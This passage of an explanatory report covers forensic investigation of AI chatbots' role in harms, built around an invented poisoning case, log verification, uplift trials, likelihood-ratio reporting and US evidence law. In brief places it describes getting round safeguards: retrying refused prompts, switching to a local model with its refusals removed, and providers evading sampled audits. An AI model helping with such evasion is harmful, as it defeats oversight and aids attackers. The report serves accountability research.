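Others would save money by checking only part of the computation. Under the scheme of Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026), the provider commits to hashes of its work and an auditor checks randomly chosen parts. Fifty random checks will find at least one wrong step 99.5 per cent of the time if 10 per cent of the steps are wrong, but only about once in 20,000 attempts if one step in a million is wrong.

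Spot checks are therefore good at catching a provider that routinely uses a cheaper model, but poor at catching one that changed a single sentence. Song's method also relies on sampling. With its default settings, a provider could replace just under half the words in every reply and still pass, and Song doesn't claim to detect small edits. This matters because a dispute after a poisoning might well be about one paragraph.

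Even a proof that covered every word wouldn't show that the man received the reply, or when. Song notes that a provider willing to pay for the whole computation can do it afterwards. Investigators would have to connect the proof to a log entry that the provider had lodged at the time, and ideally to the chat on his phone.

### Where outsiders could read the logs

The quickest option is for investigators to read the logs on the provider's premises, as METR and Redwood's researchers did when they tested OpenAI's monitoring. Ezell and colleagues suggest on-site programmes for accessing models after severe incidents. This way, no extra copies of private chats leave the building. But the provider controls the machines and may be able to see what the investigators search for.

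The provider can also destroy investigators' work by accident. In November 2024, lawyers for the news organisations told the court that OpenAI's engineers had erased search results from a machine on which the lawyers were inspecting its training data. The lawyers had no reason to think the erasure was deliberate. OpenAI blamed a configuration change that the lawyers had requested.

A secure room run by a third party would avoid this. National statistics offices already let approved researchers work with sensitive data this way, and staff check whatever the researchers want to take out. The room would hold a second copy of the chats, which thieves could target. The provider would also choose what to send, so the staff should check the records it delivers against a chain of hashes deposited earlier.

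With escrow, the provider would deposit an encrypted copy of its records with a third party in advance, and a court could release the key if something went wrong. This protects the records from deletion and later editing. The third party shouldn't also hold the key, or it could read everything. Escrow for all users would store millions of innocent conversations for longer, so it makes more sense for accounts that a filter has flagged. In the poisoning, the provider could have deposited the man's chats in week three even though the reviewer thought the risk was low.

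A court-appointed neutral seems best for finding linked accounts, because they could search other customers' data and report only the matches. American judges already appoint special masters to separate confidential legal documents from files that investigators have seized. But a neutral costs money, can start only once there is a court case, and may discard something important without the parties ever knowing.

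None of these arrangements would show what the man asked a rival's chatbot. The evidence may be split between companies, as it was with the virologists' platform, so providers would have to pool their records. With a single suspect, the police can look at the apps on his phone and ask each company for his account. Routine pooling could also find people nobody suspects yet, but it would require building a file on what millions of users ask across different services. Ezell and colleagues point out that no secure system exists for sharing such detailed incident data between organisations.

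An investigation of the poisoning could sensibly combine a fast preservation order, a neutral party to look for other accounts, and a secure room where the police and a toxicologist read what the neutral party found. After a biological attack, the strongest argument for the secure room would be that nobody could take the model's answers out of it.

### Models on the attacker's own computer

Anyone can download the weights of Llama 4 Maverick, and many smaller models run on an ordinary laptop. If the poisoner had run a downloaded model, its developer would have had no account to ban, no logs to examine, no filter score and no reviewer in week three. A week after the arrest, the developer would have known no more about the conversations than had been publicly reported.

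The police would then depend on his computer. They could hash the model file and compare the hash with that of the published file. If the hashes matched, the police would know the exact version. If not, they would know only that the files differed, perhaps because someone had altered the model to remove its refusals. The chat program might have saved his conversations and settings, but he could have turned off saving or wiped the disk. If officers found the computer running, switching it off would erase whatever was in its working memory.

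Investigators would have the weights, so unlike with a hosted model, they could run the man's prompts as often as they liked without the developer's permission. His lawyers' expert could do the same. No company could quietly update or retire the version that answered him. But if he had erased the conversations, investigators could not recover them from the weights, and an attacker has no reason to generate proofs of what his own model told him.

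He might also have used both kinds of model. Suppose a hosted model refused 40 questions about toxins, and a model on his laptop then answered all 40. The provider's logs would show only refusals for those questions, and the provider could truthfully say it hadn't answered them. But the hosted model might also have helped him choose the other model, install it and fix the errors. Those chats would look like ordinary computer support to someone searching the provider's logs for talk of poison.

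## What would a forensic standard for a model's part in a harm contain?

Even if the investigators of the poisoning get every record they ask for and the same version of the model to test, they still need a way to decide how much the model helped. Crime laboratories follow published standards for much of their work, but none of them explains how to judge uplift.

### What the existing standards cover

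The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) jointly publish several standards on digital evidence. ISO/IEC 27037 covers finding, collecting and preserving it, ISO/IEC 27042 covers analysing and interpreting it, and ISO/IEC 27043 covers the investigation as a whole. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has a similar guide, SP 800-86. Dehghantanha and Homayoun consider such documents a useful foundation, but point out that they don't deal in detail with prompts, model weights or systems that may answer the same question differently each time. The police could follow them to show that nobody had altered the chats on the man's phone, but not to learn what he could have done without the chats.

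Laboratories usually show their competence through accreditation under ISO/IEC 17025, which covers management, documentation and technical requirements. Many digital examiners opposed the standard after the United Kingdom made it mandatory for them, partly because of the cost, according to *Review of the accreditation of digital forensics in China*. Accreditation makes a laboratory less likely to mix up two phones, but it doesn't provide a method where none has been developed.

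The closest existing standard is ISO 21043-4, which ISO (2025) published in June. It sets requirements for turning observations into expert opinions in every forensic discipline, whether the opinion comes from human judgement or a statistical model. Its general rules would apply to an opinion about uplift, but they don't specify what the examiner should compare the AI model with. As of December 2025, no accrediting body was assessing laboratories against the ISO 21043 series, according to *Animal Species and Identity Testing*, a review that covers wildlife forensics.

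Standards bodies worked on AI incidents in 2026, but none appears to have started on uplift. In *AI Incident Management*, slides for a NIST workshop in May, Raunak and Cihon (2026) announced plans for recommendations on responding to misuse and malfunction. Their examples of misuse include using a model to help create a bioweapon, so the project could eventually cover uplift, but the slides don't mention how to judge whether the model's help mattered.

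ISO and IEC are also drafting ISO/IEC 25870, a standard list of facts for AI incident reports. According to Garris's *Role of ISO/IEC 25870*, the draft has 36 items so far, covering the system, the harm and the analysis, and a target date of October 2027. It would help investigators compare incidents, but it doesn't specify who should report them or when. In-Q-Tel, an investment firm that serves US intelligence agencies, goes further in a guidebook (2026) that advises organisations to prepare procedures for reproducing and verifying incidents.

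AI companies may have a large influence on any future standard. The director of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry-supported non-profit, chairs the group drafting a US standard for companies' frontier AI frameworks, according to NIST's *Speakers, Presenters, Panelists* (2026). Companies know their systems best, so it makes sense to consult them. But if they also led the drafting of a standard for judging their models after a death, they could write rules that favour them without distorting any findings.

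### Setting the questions before reading the chats

An examiner who reads the chats first may choose the question that the chats answer most clearly. Under the guideline of the European Network of Forensic Science Institutes (ENFSI, 2015), examiners should therefore write down at least two competing explanations in advance, along with the results they would expect under each.

For the poisoning, the team could compare two explanations, that the man took his method from the model and that he took it from another source. It would also need to estimate the model's uplift over a search engine and over the best rival model. Even if he copied every word from the model, the uplift could be small, because he might have been able to find the same method elsewhere in an afternoon.

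ENFSI warns examiners not to swap a hard question for an easier one. If nobody disputes whose DNA is on a man's hands, even a strong match doesn't help explain how it got there. In the poisoning, the logs might prove beyond doubt that the model produced a certain paragraph, and a careless reader could take this as proof that the paragraph mattered to the outcome.

The team should also decide in advance what kind of person to compare the man with, what counts as success and how long participants get. In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) set a minimum and a maximum level of training for their participants. In chemistry, for example, they needed at least one college-level course but could not have finished a degree. For a particular suspect, the police could tell the team about his education, money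 and equipment, and the team could recruit people like him.

These choices can greatly change the result. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, found that novices with AI models were 4.16 times as accurate on computer-based tasks as novices with only the internet. In the laboratory trial with 153 people, the central estimate for a typical task was only about 1.4 times. The two studies measured different things, so neither refutes the other, but an examiner who had already formed a view could pick the kind of test that supported it. Hong and colleagues limited their own freedom to make such choices by registering the laboratory trial's design before participants began and its analysis plan before the unblinding. A forensic team could do something similar by lodging its plan with the court.

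Hindsight is harder to remove. When an examiner already knows the results, ENFSI suggests that another examiner make the assessment without knowing them. In the poisoning case, someone who hasn't read the chats could set the questions, but would still know that a woman had died.

### Replaying the man's prompts

Intact logs show what the model told the man, and a replay shows how typical those answers were. Suppose the model refused one of his requests in week two, and the team repeats that request 200 times on the same version with the same settings and filters. If the model refuses 120 times, its refusal rate is about 60 per cent, with a 95 per cent interval of 53 to 67. A user who tried three times would have an almost four in five chance of getting at least one answer. The provider could truthfully say that its model had refused him, but the refusal would be weak evidence that its safeguards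 worked.

The team should give the model the recorded conversation up to each of his prompts and ask only for the next answer. If the team entered only his prompts in order, the model's first answer might mention different things this time, and his next question ("What about the second one?") might make no sense.

Sardianos, Pla and colleagues (2026), in *HANSARD*, propose a similar approach for incidents involving AI agents. Besides the usual logs, their system would save the number that seeds the model's random choices. Investigators would then remove one agent's contribution, rerun the incident many times and see how often the harm still happened. The report would state the margin of error and the threshold for calling something a cause. If investigators found no cause, they would have to say how far they had looked, and nobody could treat the result as exoneration.

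This could work quite well for an attack that agents carried out by themselves. But nobody can go back and see what the poisoner would have done without his chatbot, so his case also needs tests with other people.

If the provider has retired the model, the team can still read what it told the man but can't measure how often it would have said the same thing. A newer version may be more capable or refuse more often, so its results may differ. At the NIST workshop, Kyriakos Lambros of the security company Zenity said AI forensics collapses without a "reproducibility envelope" captured before the incident. For a hosted model, this would probably mean keeping every released version in working order for some years, along with its filters and standing instructions.

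### Testing people who have only a search engine

The simplest comparison is to give the man's questions to people with a search engine and see whether they find the answers. But his questions in week four may depend on what the model taught him in the first three weeks. If they do, anyone given those questions also benefits from that earlier help. The test would then show whether someone who already knows what to ask could find the answers, which is useful but much narrower than whether the man could have managed without the model.

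For a full comparison, participants should start with roughly what the man knew in week one. One group would have a search engine, another would also have the model, and ideally a third would have a rival's model. Gupta and colleagues distinguish between helping to create a plan and helping to improve an existing one. If the man's notes show that he had a plan before he opened the chatbot, participants should start with a plan of similar quality.

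The team shouldn't have hundreds of volunteers spend five weeks learning to poison someone, so it would need a harmless task that requires similar skills. This would introduce another error, because a model that refuses some questions about toxins would probably answer every question about the harmless task, and the experiment would overstate the model's help. The team could partly correct for this by blocking answers at the refusal rate it found in the replays.

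The larger obstacle is the number of people a trial needs. In an earlier example, 12 per cent succeeded with the model and 8 per cent with search alone. A trial would need almost 900 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that difference by the usual statistical standard. Real trials have been much smaller. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) describes a pilot too small to give statistically significant results, and even the trial with 153 people required 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks.

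No court will pay for an experiment with 1,800 people after one death. A public laboratory could instead run large experiments on each major model, covering several kinds of task, and examiners could use the results in many cases. Forensic scientists already rely on general data about how often a type of glass or DNA profile occurs. For rare kinds of evidence, ENFSI allows simulations tailored to the case. In cases involving a model, these could be smaller experiments with people who resemble the suspect. Experiments would also need fewer people if they measured progress on each part of the task rather than only complete success.

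### Scoring the results blind

Subject experts would then score both groups' work without knowing who had used the model. Somebody should first put all the work into the same plain format, because experts may recognise a chatbot's style. The man's own notes could be mixed in, so that the experts judge them by the same standard.

Gupta and colleagues, most of whom worked at Amazon, had experts assess plans in this way. By one measure, they found expert-level instruction in several weapons domains, but they confirmed a material advantage over public tools only in the radiological domain. An examiner who shows a jury an impressive answer from the model therefore hasn't shown that the model made much difference. Zhang and colleagues also found that models working alone often did better than novices using them, so testing a model without a novice can exaggerate what a novice would get from it.

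For this reason, the team also has to look at what the man did. Mistakes are particularly useful evidence, as they are for teachers trying to detect copying. Suppose the model recommended a pointless extra step, and he took it. In the tests, 80 of 100 people who got this advice followed it, while only 4 of 100 people with a search engine took the same step. He was then 20 times as likely to take the step if he got the method from the model than if he got it elsewhere. This figure is the likelihood ratio, which also determined how much a provider's denial should change an outsider's mind.

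A second team should repeat the work with its own participants and experts, and without seeing the first team's results. It should also choose its own baseline, because if the first team's baseline was unsuitable, reusing it would probably produce the same wrong answer. If one team gets a ratio of 20 and the other gets 2, the report should give both, because an average would hide how much the answer depends on who does the work.

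### When the answers are dangerous

After a biological attack, replaying a prompt 200 times might produce 200 sets of dangerous instructions, some better than what the attacker received. The standard would need to limit replays to examiners with security clearance, working on machines with no outside connection. Examiners could stop once they had enough answers for a reliable estimate, and publish scores rather than the answers.

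Few people have both the clearance and the expertise, and some of them will have worked for AI companies. The second team would have to come from the same small pool. Those who decide what is safe to publish can also have a conflict of interest. An advisory board of biosecurity, virology and national-security experts authorised publication of the trial by Hong and colleagues. Two funders, including the Frontier Model Forum, each had a representative on the board. The funders had no authority over the trial's design, and a standard could also keep funders out of the decision to publish.

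### How to word the findings

When Anthropic calls its model's help "limited", readers don't know how much help that is, or whether OpenAI would use the word in the same way. ENFSI suggests a scale that ties each phrase to a range of likelihood ratios:

| Likelihood ratio | Support for one explanation over the other |
|---|---|
| 1 | None |
| 2 to 10 | Weak |
| 10 to 100 | Moderate |
| 100 to 1,000 | Moderately strong |
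| 1,000 to 10,000 | Strong |
| 10,000 to 1,000,000 | Very strong |
| Above 1,000,000 | Extremely strong |

The examiner has to work out the ratio and then use the phrase that goes with it. On this scale, the pointless step gives moderate support to the explanation that the man took his method from the model. Even if none of the 100 people with a search engine had taken that step, the true rate could still be about 3 per cent, which would make the ratio only 27, so a test of this size can't justify the word "strong" by itself.

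The examiner should also report only the ratio. *The Prosecutor's Fallacy and Expert Testimony* (2025) explains that the expert supplies the ratio and the judge or jury supplies the odds they held beforehand. With a ratio of 20, someone who initially thought there was a 30 per cent chance that the man took his method from the model should now put it at about 90 per cent. Someone who started at 1 per cent should now put it at about 17 per cent. An expert who says the man "probably" took his method from the model has added her own starting estimate, which may have no basis in her expertise.

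*Likelihood Ratio as Weight of Forensic Evidence* (2017) objects that the ratio is personal too, because it depends on the expert's assumptions, and asks experts to report the range of ratios that reasonable assumptions allow. For the pointless step, chance variation in the two groups alone gives a 95 per cent interval of about 8 to 52, or weak to moderate support. If a popular forum had recommended the same step, the ratio could be lower still. This is a good reason to report the range, but the objection applies even more to an adjective alone, which also depends on assumptions and doesn't reveal them.

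A strong finding might read as follows, with invented figures:

> We considered whether the man took his method from the model or from another source. Two pages of his notes match the model's answer in week four almost word for word, and we found that text nowhere else. We consider this evidence more than 1,000 times more probable if he took the method from the model than if he took it from another source, which is strong support for the model as the source. In our tests, 60 of 200 people completed a similar task with the model, and 12 of 200 did so with only a search engine. On these figures, at least 80 per cent of the successes with the model depended on it. The 95 per cent interval for this lower limit is 64 to 89 per cent. We did not test rival models.

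A weak one might read:

> We compared the same two explanations. The man's method contains a mistake that the model also made. This is about five times more probable if he took the method from the model, which weakly supports that explanation and does not support the other. In our tests, 30 of 200 people succeeded with the model and 20 of 200 with only a search engine. These figures imply that at least 33 per cent of the successes with the model depended on it, but the interval for this lower limit runs from 0 to 61 per cent, so the tests do not show whether the model made a difference.

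The sentence about "no support for the other" follows a warning from ENFSI that readers can mistake weak support for one explanation for support for its rival. An inconclusive finding needs a similar safeguard:

> The provider had deleted the first 12 days of conversations and retired the model before we could test it. We cannot estimate how probable our findings are under either explanation, so we give no opinion on whether the model helped, and our lack of an opinion is not a finding that it did not help.

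Each report should also state how often the method gives wrong answers. For now, every examiner would have to write "unknown".

### Measuring the error rate

Courts accepted several other forensic methods for decades without that number. In 2009, the US National Research Council concluded in *Strengthening Forensic Science in the United States* that only nuclear DNA analysis had been rigorously shown to connect a trace to a particular person consistently and with a high degree of certainty. In 2016, the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology found that bite-mark comparison fell far short of scientific validity, and that examiners couldn't consistently agree on whether an injury was a human bite.

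Bite-mark examiners had a professional board, certification and written guidelines, but the Council concluded that none of this could replace tests of whether the method gives the right answer. A method for judging uplift could likewise gain all three without being shown to be accurate. Each step described above is sensible, and several come from respectable studies, but nobody seems to have tested the whole procedure on even one suspect. Dehghantanha and Homayoun call their own workflow for AI investigations "a first scaffold, not a validated standard". *A guideline for the validation of likelihood ratio methods* covers questions of source, such as whether two fingerprints come from the same finger, but not what someone would have done without a tool.

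To measure how often examiners are wrong, researchers need cases where they already know whether the model helped. They could ask volunteers to do difficult but harmless projects with a chatbot and secretly make some of the chatbots useless for the crucial step. Examiners would then judge from each volunteer's logs and notes whether the chatbot had helped with that step. The researchers would count a false alarm each time an examiner reported help from a chatbot they had made useless for it.

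Missed help is harder to test, because nobody can observe what a particular volunteer would have done without the model. The researchers could choose a project that 2 per cent of people finish with a search engine and 60 per cent finish with a good model. Roughly 97 per cent or more of those who finished with the model would have needed it, so an examiner who often reported no help would almost certainly be wrong.

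Such tests also have to be fairly large. If the examiners raise no false alarms in 20 cases, their true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 14 per cent. They would need about 60 cases without an error to show that it was below 5 per cent. Harmless projects may also be easier to judge than a poisoning. If a standards body published the procedure before anyone had tested it this way, a provider could follow every step, report that its model had made little difference and cite the standard as proof that the finding was reliable.

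## What would a court make of a provider's own finding?

Suppose the family of the woman who died in the invented poisoning sues the provider for negligence in a US federal court, before there is a tested method of judging uplift. Three weeks after the arrest, the provider's threat-intelligence team finished a 20-page internal report. Its appendix holds the man's chats, the filter's scores and the reviewer's note from week three. Two sentences in the main text matter most to the lawsuit: "The reviewer should have opened the other conversations" and "The model gave the user limited uplift."

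The judge would consider the report part by part, because different rules apply to different parts. The family may be able to show the jury a sentence that the provider couldn't use.

### Getting hold of the report

Before a civil trial, each side can demand relevant documents from the other. A provider asked for its report would probably claim that it is privileged. Attorney–client privilege covers confidential communications between a company's staff and its lawyers for the purpose of legal advice, and in *Upjohn v. United States* (1981) the Supreme Court applied it to an internal investigation. A related rule protects "work product", meaning documents prepared because of an expected lawsuit. These protections are why companies put lawyers in charge of investigations after an accident. A respectable argument for the practice is that employees may be more candid if their words won't reach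 the other side.

Privilege doesn't cover the underlying facts. The family's lawyers couldn't ask what the reviewer told the company's lawyers, but they could ask her under oath which chats she had read in week three.

Hiring a lawyer also doesn't make every report privileged. In 2019, a hacker took data on about 100 million Americans from the bank Capital One, which already had a contract with the security company Mandiant to investigate such incidents. After the breach, the bank's law firm signed an agreement for Mandiant to do the same work on the same terms, but report to the lawyers. Customers sued and asked for Mandiant's report. In 2020, a federal court in Virginia ordered the bank to hand it over, because the bank hadn't shown that the report would have been substantially different without the prospect of a lawsuit. The bank had also given copies to about 50 employees, four regulators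 and its accountants.

An AI provider might have the same difficulty. Anthropic's staff wrote a summary for each of the 832 accounts it banned for cyber misuse, and a company that routinely writes such summaries would struggle to argue that it wrote another because of a lawsuit. The provider could run two investigations, one for the business and one for its lawyers. The retailer Target did this after a data breach, and in 2015 a court mostly let it keep the lawyers' investigation private. But the family could then demand the findings of the business investigation.

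The provider could also lose protection for the report by disclosing or relying on it. Most courts would hold that it gave up attorney–client privilege by handing the report to the police, although work-product protection is harder to lose. A press statement that only mentions the review might not entitle the family to see the rest of it. But if the provider relied on the review in front of a jury, it couldn't fairly keep the unfavourable pages secret.

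### If the records are gone

A company has to preserve relevant records once it can reasonably expect a lawsuit. The provider had surely reached that point by the time it told the public that its model had added nothing. It wouldn't owe a penalty for chats that it had deleted earlier under an ordinary 30-day schedule. If it let the schedule keep running, the judge would turn to Federal Rule of Civil Procedure 37(e), which works in steps:

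1. The judge decides whether the provider took reasonable steps to keep the records.
2. If it didn't, the judge checks whether the family can replace them. The man's phone may still hold the chats, but not the filter scores or the reviewer's note.
3. If the loss harms the family's case, the judge can order measures to repair that harm, such as letting the family tell the jury what is missing.
4. Only if the provider intended to deprive the family of the records can the judge tell jurors to presume they were unfavourable, or decide the case against the company.

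The penalties in the last step require intent, and even gross carelessness isn't enough. Intent is hard to prove when software deletes everything automatically, so a provider that is slow to switch off deletion may face only a modest remedy. The rule also covers only stored information that once existed, so it doesn't help the family if reviewers never wrote down their reasons because the provider didn't require them to.

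Plaintiffs in the copyright cases against OpenAI have asked for penalties of this kind. *News orgs win fight to access 20M ChatGPT logs* (Belanger, 2026) reported in January that news organisations wanted sanctions and the recovery of potentially millions of deleted chats. In March, the magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs but put off deciding a request for sanctions, according to *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (Bloomberg Law, 2026).

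A model's weights are stored information too. No court appears to have decided whether a lawsuit over a model's answers requires the provider to keep that model in working order after retiring it.

### Authenticating the logs

If the family gets the report and its appendix, whoever wants to use the chats in court must show that they are genuine. Federal Rule of Evidence 901 requires only enough evidence for a reasonable jury to conclude that they are.

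A party used to need a witness to authenticate electronic records, but since 2017 a written certificate from a qualified person has usually been enough. Rule 902(13) covers records generated by an electronic system, so an engineer could certify how the provider's logging system works and that it produces accurate records. Rule 902(14) covers copies of electronic data, so an examiner who copied the chats from the man's phone could certify that the copy's hash matched the original's. The party must tell its opponent in advance, and the opponent can still dispute the records.

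A certificate can show that the filter gave a conversation a score of 0.31, but not that the score was sensible. *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)* discusses a concern that one part of Rule 901 fails to separate these two matters, because it lets a party authenticate a result by showing that the process behind it is accurate.

Someone might also fabricate a chat. If the family produced a screenshot of a conversation that the provider had deleted, the provider could call it a fake, and there would be no log to check. The federal judiciary has considered a special rule for suspected AI fakes, but Baker Botts' *Existing Rules, Emerging Changes* (2026) reports that only 15 of 931 surveyed judges had seen evidence challenged on that ground. Under the draft rule it describes, a party alleging a fake would first need some evidence of AI fabrication. The other side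 would then have to prove that the item was more likely than not genuine, which is a higher standard than the present one. If the draft covered screenshots, it could help a provider that had deleted the only copy that could settle the dispute.

### Hearsay, and who offers the report

Hearsay is a statement made outside the trial that a party offers as evidence that the statement is true. Courts generally exclude it because the other side can't cross-examine the person who made it.

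Much of the appendix avoids this problem. *Rule 801. Definitions That Apply to This Article; Exclusions from Hearsay* defines a "statement" as something only a person can make, and the filter isn't a person. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), which drafts changes to the federal rules, also thinks the hearsay rule probably doesn't apply to the output of an AI system. The family would offer the model's answers to show what the man had read, whether or not the answers were correct.

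The reviewer's note is a person's statement, so it may be hearsay, but the hearsay rule has an exception for business records. The exception covers a record that someone with knowledge made at the time, as a regular practice of the business, unless the other side shows that the record is untrustworthy. The reviewer wrote her note as part of her normal work, before anyone had died, so either side could probably use it.

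The provider would have more trouble getting the report admitted as evidence. In *Palmer v. Hoffman* (1943), a man sued a railway after a collision at a level crossing killed his wife. Two days after the accident, the train's engineer had given a statement to a railway official and a representative of the state. He died before the trial, and the railway offered his statement as a business record. The Supreme Court refused to admit it, although the railway regularly took such statements, because their main use was "in litigating, not in railroading".

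Later judges have read the case mainly as a warning about motive, so it doesn't exclude every accident report. The provider could argue that its team investigates all serious misuse to improve its safeguards. That argument is harder to make if it has already told the judge that the report was work product, written because it expected a lawsuit.

The family faces no such obstacle, because a company's statements aren't hearsay when its opponent offers them. The same is true of statements its employees made, while they worked there, about matters within their jobs. The rule is one-sided because a company cannot reasonably object that it had no chance to cross-examine itself. The table shows the likely results if the report isn't privileged.

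| Part of the report | If the provider offers it | If the family offers it |
|---|---|---|
| Chats and filter scores | Usually admissible once authenticated | Usually admissible once authenticated |
| Reviewer's note from week three | Probably admissible as a business record | Admissible as a business record or as the company's own statement |
| "The reviewer should have opened the other conversations" | Probably hearsay, and the provider wouldn't want it | Admissible as the company's own statement |
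| "The model gave the user limited uplift" | Probably hearsay, so the provider needs an expert witness | Admissible, but useful only for attacking the company's investigation |

If the family read the third item aloud, the provider might insist that the jury hear the fourth too. Under Rule 106, a party can require its opponent to introduce any other part of a document that "in fairness" the jury should consider at the same time. Since December 2023 it can do so even if that part is hearsay, according to the text in DRI's *Amendments to the Federal Rules of Evidence Effective December 1, 2023*. The judge might still refuse, because the jury can understand the sentence about the reviewer without the one about uplift. The family would have a stronger claim under the rule if the provider showed the jury only the model's refusals, because the model's next answer might have given the man what he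 wanted.

If there are too many chats to read in court, Rule 1006 allows a summary. According to the American Association for Justice's *Rule Changes Effective Dec. 1, 2024*, the summary can be evidence even if the jury doesn't see the records behind it. The other side must still have access to those records, so a provider couldn't rely on a summary and withhold the chats.

Another change may help the family with witnesses who have left the company. Suppose the reviewer's manager resigned, told a friend that she had wanted to call the police, and then testified at trial that she hadn't wanted to. Because she had already left the provider when she spoke to the friend, her remark isn't the company's statement. Under the old rule, the family could use it to make her look unreliable, but not to prove that she had wanted to call. The U.S. Supreme Court (2026) adopted an amendment, due to take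 effect on 1 December 2026, that lets jurors treat an earlier inconsistent statement as evidence of the facts if the witness testifies and the lawyers can cross-examine her. Bloomberg Law's *Federal Rules Changes Run the Gamut. Practitioners Must Take Note* explains that the earlier statement previously had to come from a trial or similar formal proceeding.

If the provider lowered the filter's threshold after the death, Rule 407 would also stop the family from using that change to prove negligence, since companies might otherwise hesitate to fix problems. The rule covers only changes made after the harm, so if OpenAI's newer criteria for calling the police were already in force before the Tumbler Ridge shooting, it wouldn't keep a jury from hearing about them.

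### Expert evidence

The provider would need an expert who meets Rule 702 to tell the jury that the uplift was limited. The judge must find it more likely than not that the expert's knowledge will help the jury, and that the expert has enough facts and has reliably applied reliable methods. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), the Supreme Court listed some factors for judges to consider: whether anyone has tested the method, whether other experts have reviewed it, its error rate, the standards that control its use, and how widely experts in the field accept it.

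A finding of "limited uplift" by the threat-intelligence team would do badly on this list, because nobody knows how often such findings are wrong. The Supreme Court added in *General Electric v. Joiner* (1997) that a judge doesn't have to admit an opinion connected to the data only by the expert's own word, and an investigator who reads five weeks of chats and then calls the uplift "limited" is giving that kind of opinion.

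The provider's expert could still be an employee. The family's lawyers would ask about her salary and shares, and the jurors could decide how much those mattered. She could also explain how the filter works without giving any opinion on uplift. An outside toxicologist could use the internal report to form his own opinion, but the provider would then have to disclose any facts in the report that he had considered.

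Rule 702 could still hurt the family more than the provider. The family has to prove that the provider's negligence caused the death. If the judge excluded both sides' experts because there is no reliable method for judging uplift, a claim that depended on uplift would probably fail. The provider, which doesn't have to prove that its model made no difference, therefore benefits in court from the lack of a standard, even if its own finding never reaches the jury.

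The provider's team may also have used a model to sort the man's chats by risk, and the provider might offer the results through an employee who ran the program without knowing how it worked. Rule 702 clearly covers AI output only when an expert relies on it, so the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules proposed Rule 707, which would apply the same reliability tests when there is no expert. After public comments, the Committee revised the draft so that a party would ordinarily need an expert to explain how the AI system reliably produced the result, and would have to give its opponent advance notice.

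The American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association told the Committee that parties were already using AI output without experts, especially in criminal cases. Others thought there was no problem to solve yet. In May 2026, the Committee decided not to recommend the rule for the time being, which put it more than three years away at the earliest, according to Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026). Baker Botts reports that panellists at an October meeting had trouble separating AI output from ordinary software. *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* (Overley, 2026) says that by November officials were "inching toward mothballing" the AI rules project.

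The man's chats would probably fall outside Rule 707 anyway, because the family would be using them to show what answers he got from the model, not as expert evidence about toxins.

### What the family has to prove about causation

*AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots (2026)* predicts that the negligence and wrongful-death claims in chatbot cases will probably be decided on causation and depend heavily on the facts of each case. The usual test for causation is whether the harm would have happened "but for" the defendant's wrongful conduct.

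A study of uplift compares a person who has the model with a similar person who doesn't, whereas the jury would compare what happened with what would have happened if the provider had been careful. The family might say that a careful provider would have made its model refuse a question in week four. The jurors would then have to decide what the man would have done after that refusal, when he could still ask the model other questions. The family might also say that a careful reviewer would have called the police in week three, and the jurors would have to decide whether the police would have stopped him.

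The argument that the information was public is relevant to the first claim but has almost no bearing on the second, which concerns the reviewer. If officers had arrested the man in week three, it wouldn't have mattered where he could have read about toxins. A finding of limited uplift could therefore be entirely correct without resolving the claim about the reviewer.

For the claim about the refusal, the family has to show that the death, more likely than not, would not have happened without the provider's failure. Experiments could show this by themselves only if access to the forbidden answer more than doubled the success rate, according to the formula for the probability of necessity.

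Some courts have used this reasoning. The plaintiffs in *Daubert* blamed birth defects on Bendectin, a drug for morning sickness. When the case returned to the Ninth Circuit in 1995, the judges required evidence that the drug had more than doubled the risk. Other courts treat a doubled risk as one piece of evidence among several. Their approach suits the poisoning better, because the jury could learn something about this man from two pages copied from the model's answers that it couldn't learn from an average.

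California juries decide whether the defendant's conduct was a "substantial factor" in the harm, meaning more than a remote or trivial one. Judges there normally add that conduct isn't a substantial factor if the same harm would have happened without it, which makes the test harder to meet than it sounds. The main exception is for two causes that were each enough by themselves, such as two fires that merge and burn down a house. If two chatbots had each given the man a complete method and he had used both, neither provider could defend itself by saying that the other's method would have caused the harm anyway.

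Unlike the second fire, a library book that he never opened played no part in the death. It matters only as evidence of what he would have done without the model's answer. The argument that the information was public therefore helps the provider if the jurors think he would probably have looked for the book, found it and managed to follow it. If he would not have succeeded until a year later, the provider could still be liable, although the family might receive less money.

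The provider would also argue that the man's crime broke the link between its conduct and the death. A deliberate crime often breaks that link, unless the defendant could have foreseen it. OpenAI makes a similar argument in the Florida State University case. Curley reports that the company says it couldn't have known what the gunman planned. In the poisoning case, the flag in week three and the sentence about the reviewer would make that argument harder.

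### Rulings on the chats themselves

No jury appears to have decided how much a chatbot contributed to a killing, and no US court appears to have ruled on expert testimony from a provider about uplift. Judges in the chatbot cases have so far ruled mainly on preliminary matters, including who can read the logs.

Courts have been wary of letting OpenAI choose what others see. In the New York Times case, the court ordered it to produce a whole sample of logs instead of its own selection. *OpenAI Loses Privacy Gambit* (Lee, 2026) reports that the judge called users' privacy interests "sincere" but distinguished the users from people whose phones had been tapped, because they had sent their messages to OpenAI voluntarily.

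Infobae's *Una jueza de California rechazó ocultar las conversaciones de ChatGPT* (2026) reports that a California judge refused OpenAI's request to keep the logs sealed in the Tumbler Ridge cases. OpenAI had said that Canadian police told courts in British Columbia they were worried about early disclosure. CityNews reports that the judge also refused the plaintiffs' request to redact potentially sexual content involving a minor, because ChatGPT's responses to a user who said she was a minor with mental health problems were "a central issue".

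In another case, Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and himself in Connecticut in August 2025. Her estate sued OpenAI and Microsoft that December, alleging that ChatGPT had validated his paranoid beliefs about her (Associated Press report in Fortune, 2025). According to Particle's *Estate Sues OpenAI and Microsoft, Alleging ChatGPT Fueled Murder-Suicide*, the complaint also accuses OpenAI of withholding the complete chat history and citing a separate confidentiality agreement. Particle adds that Ars Technica found no clear OpenAI policy on what happens to users' data after they die.

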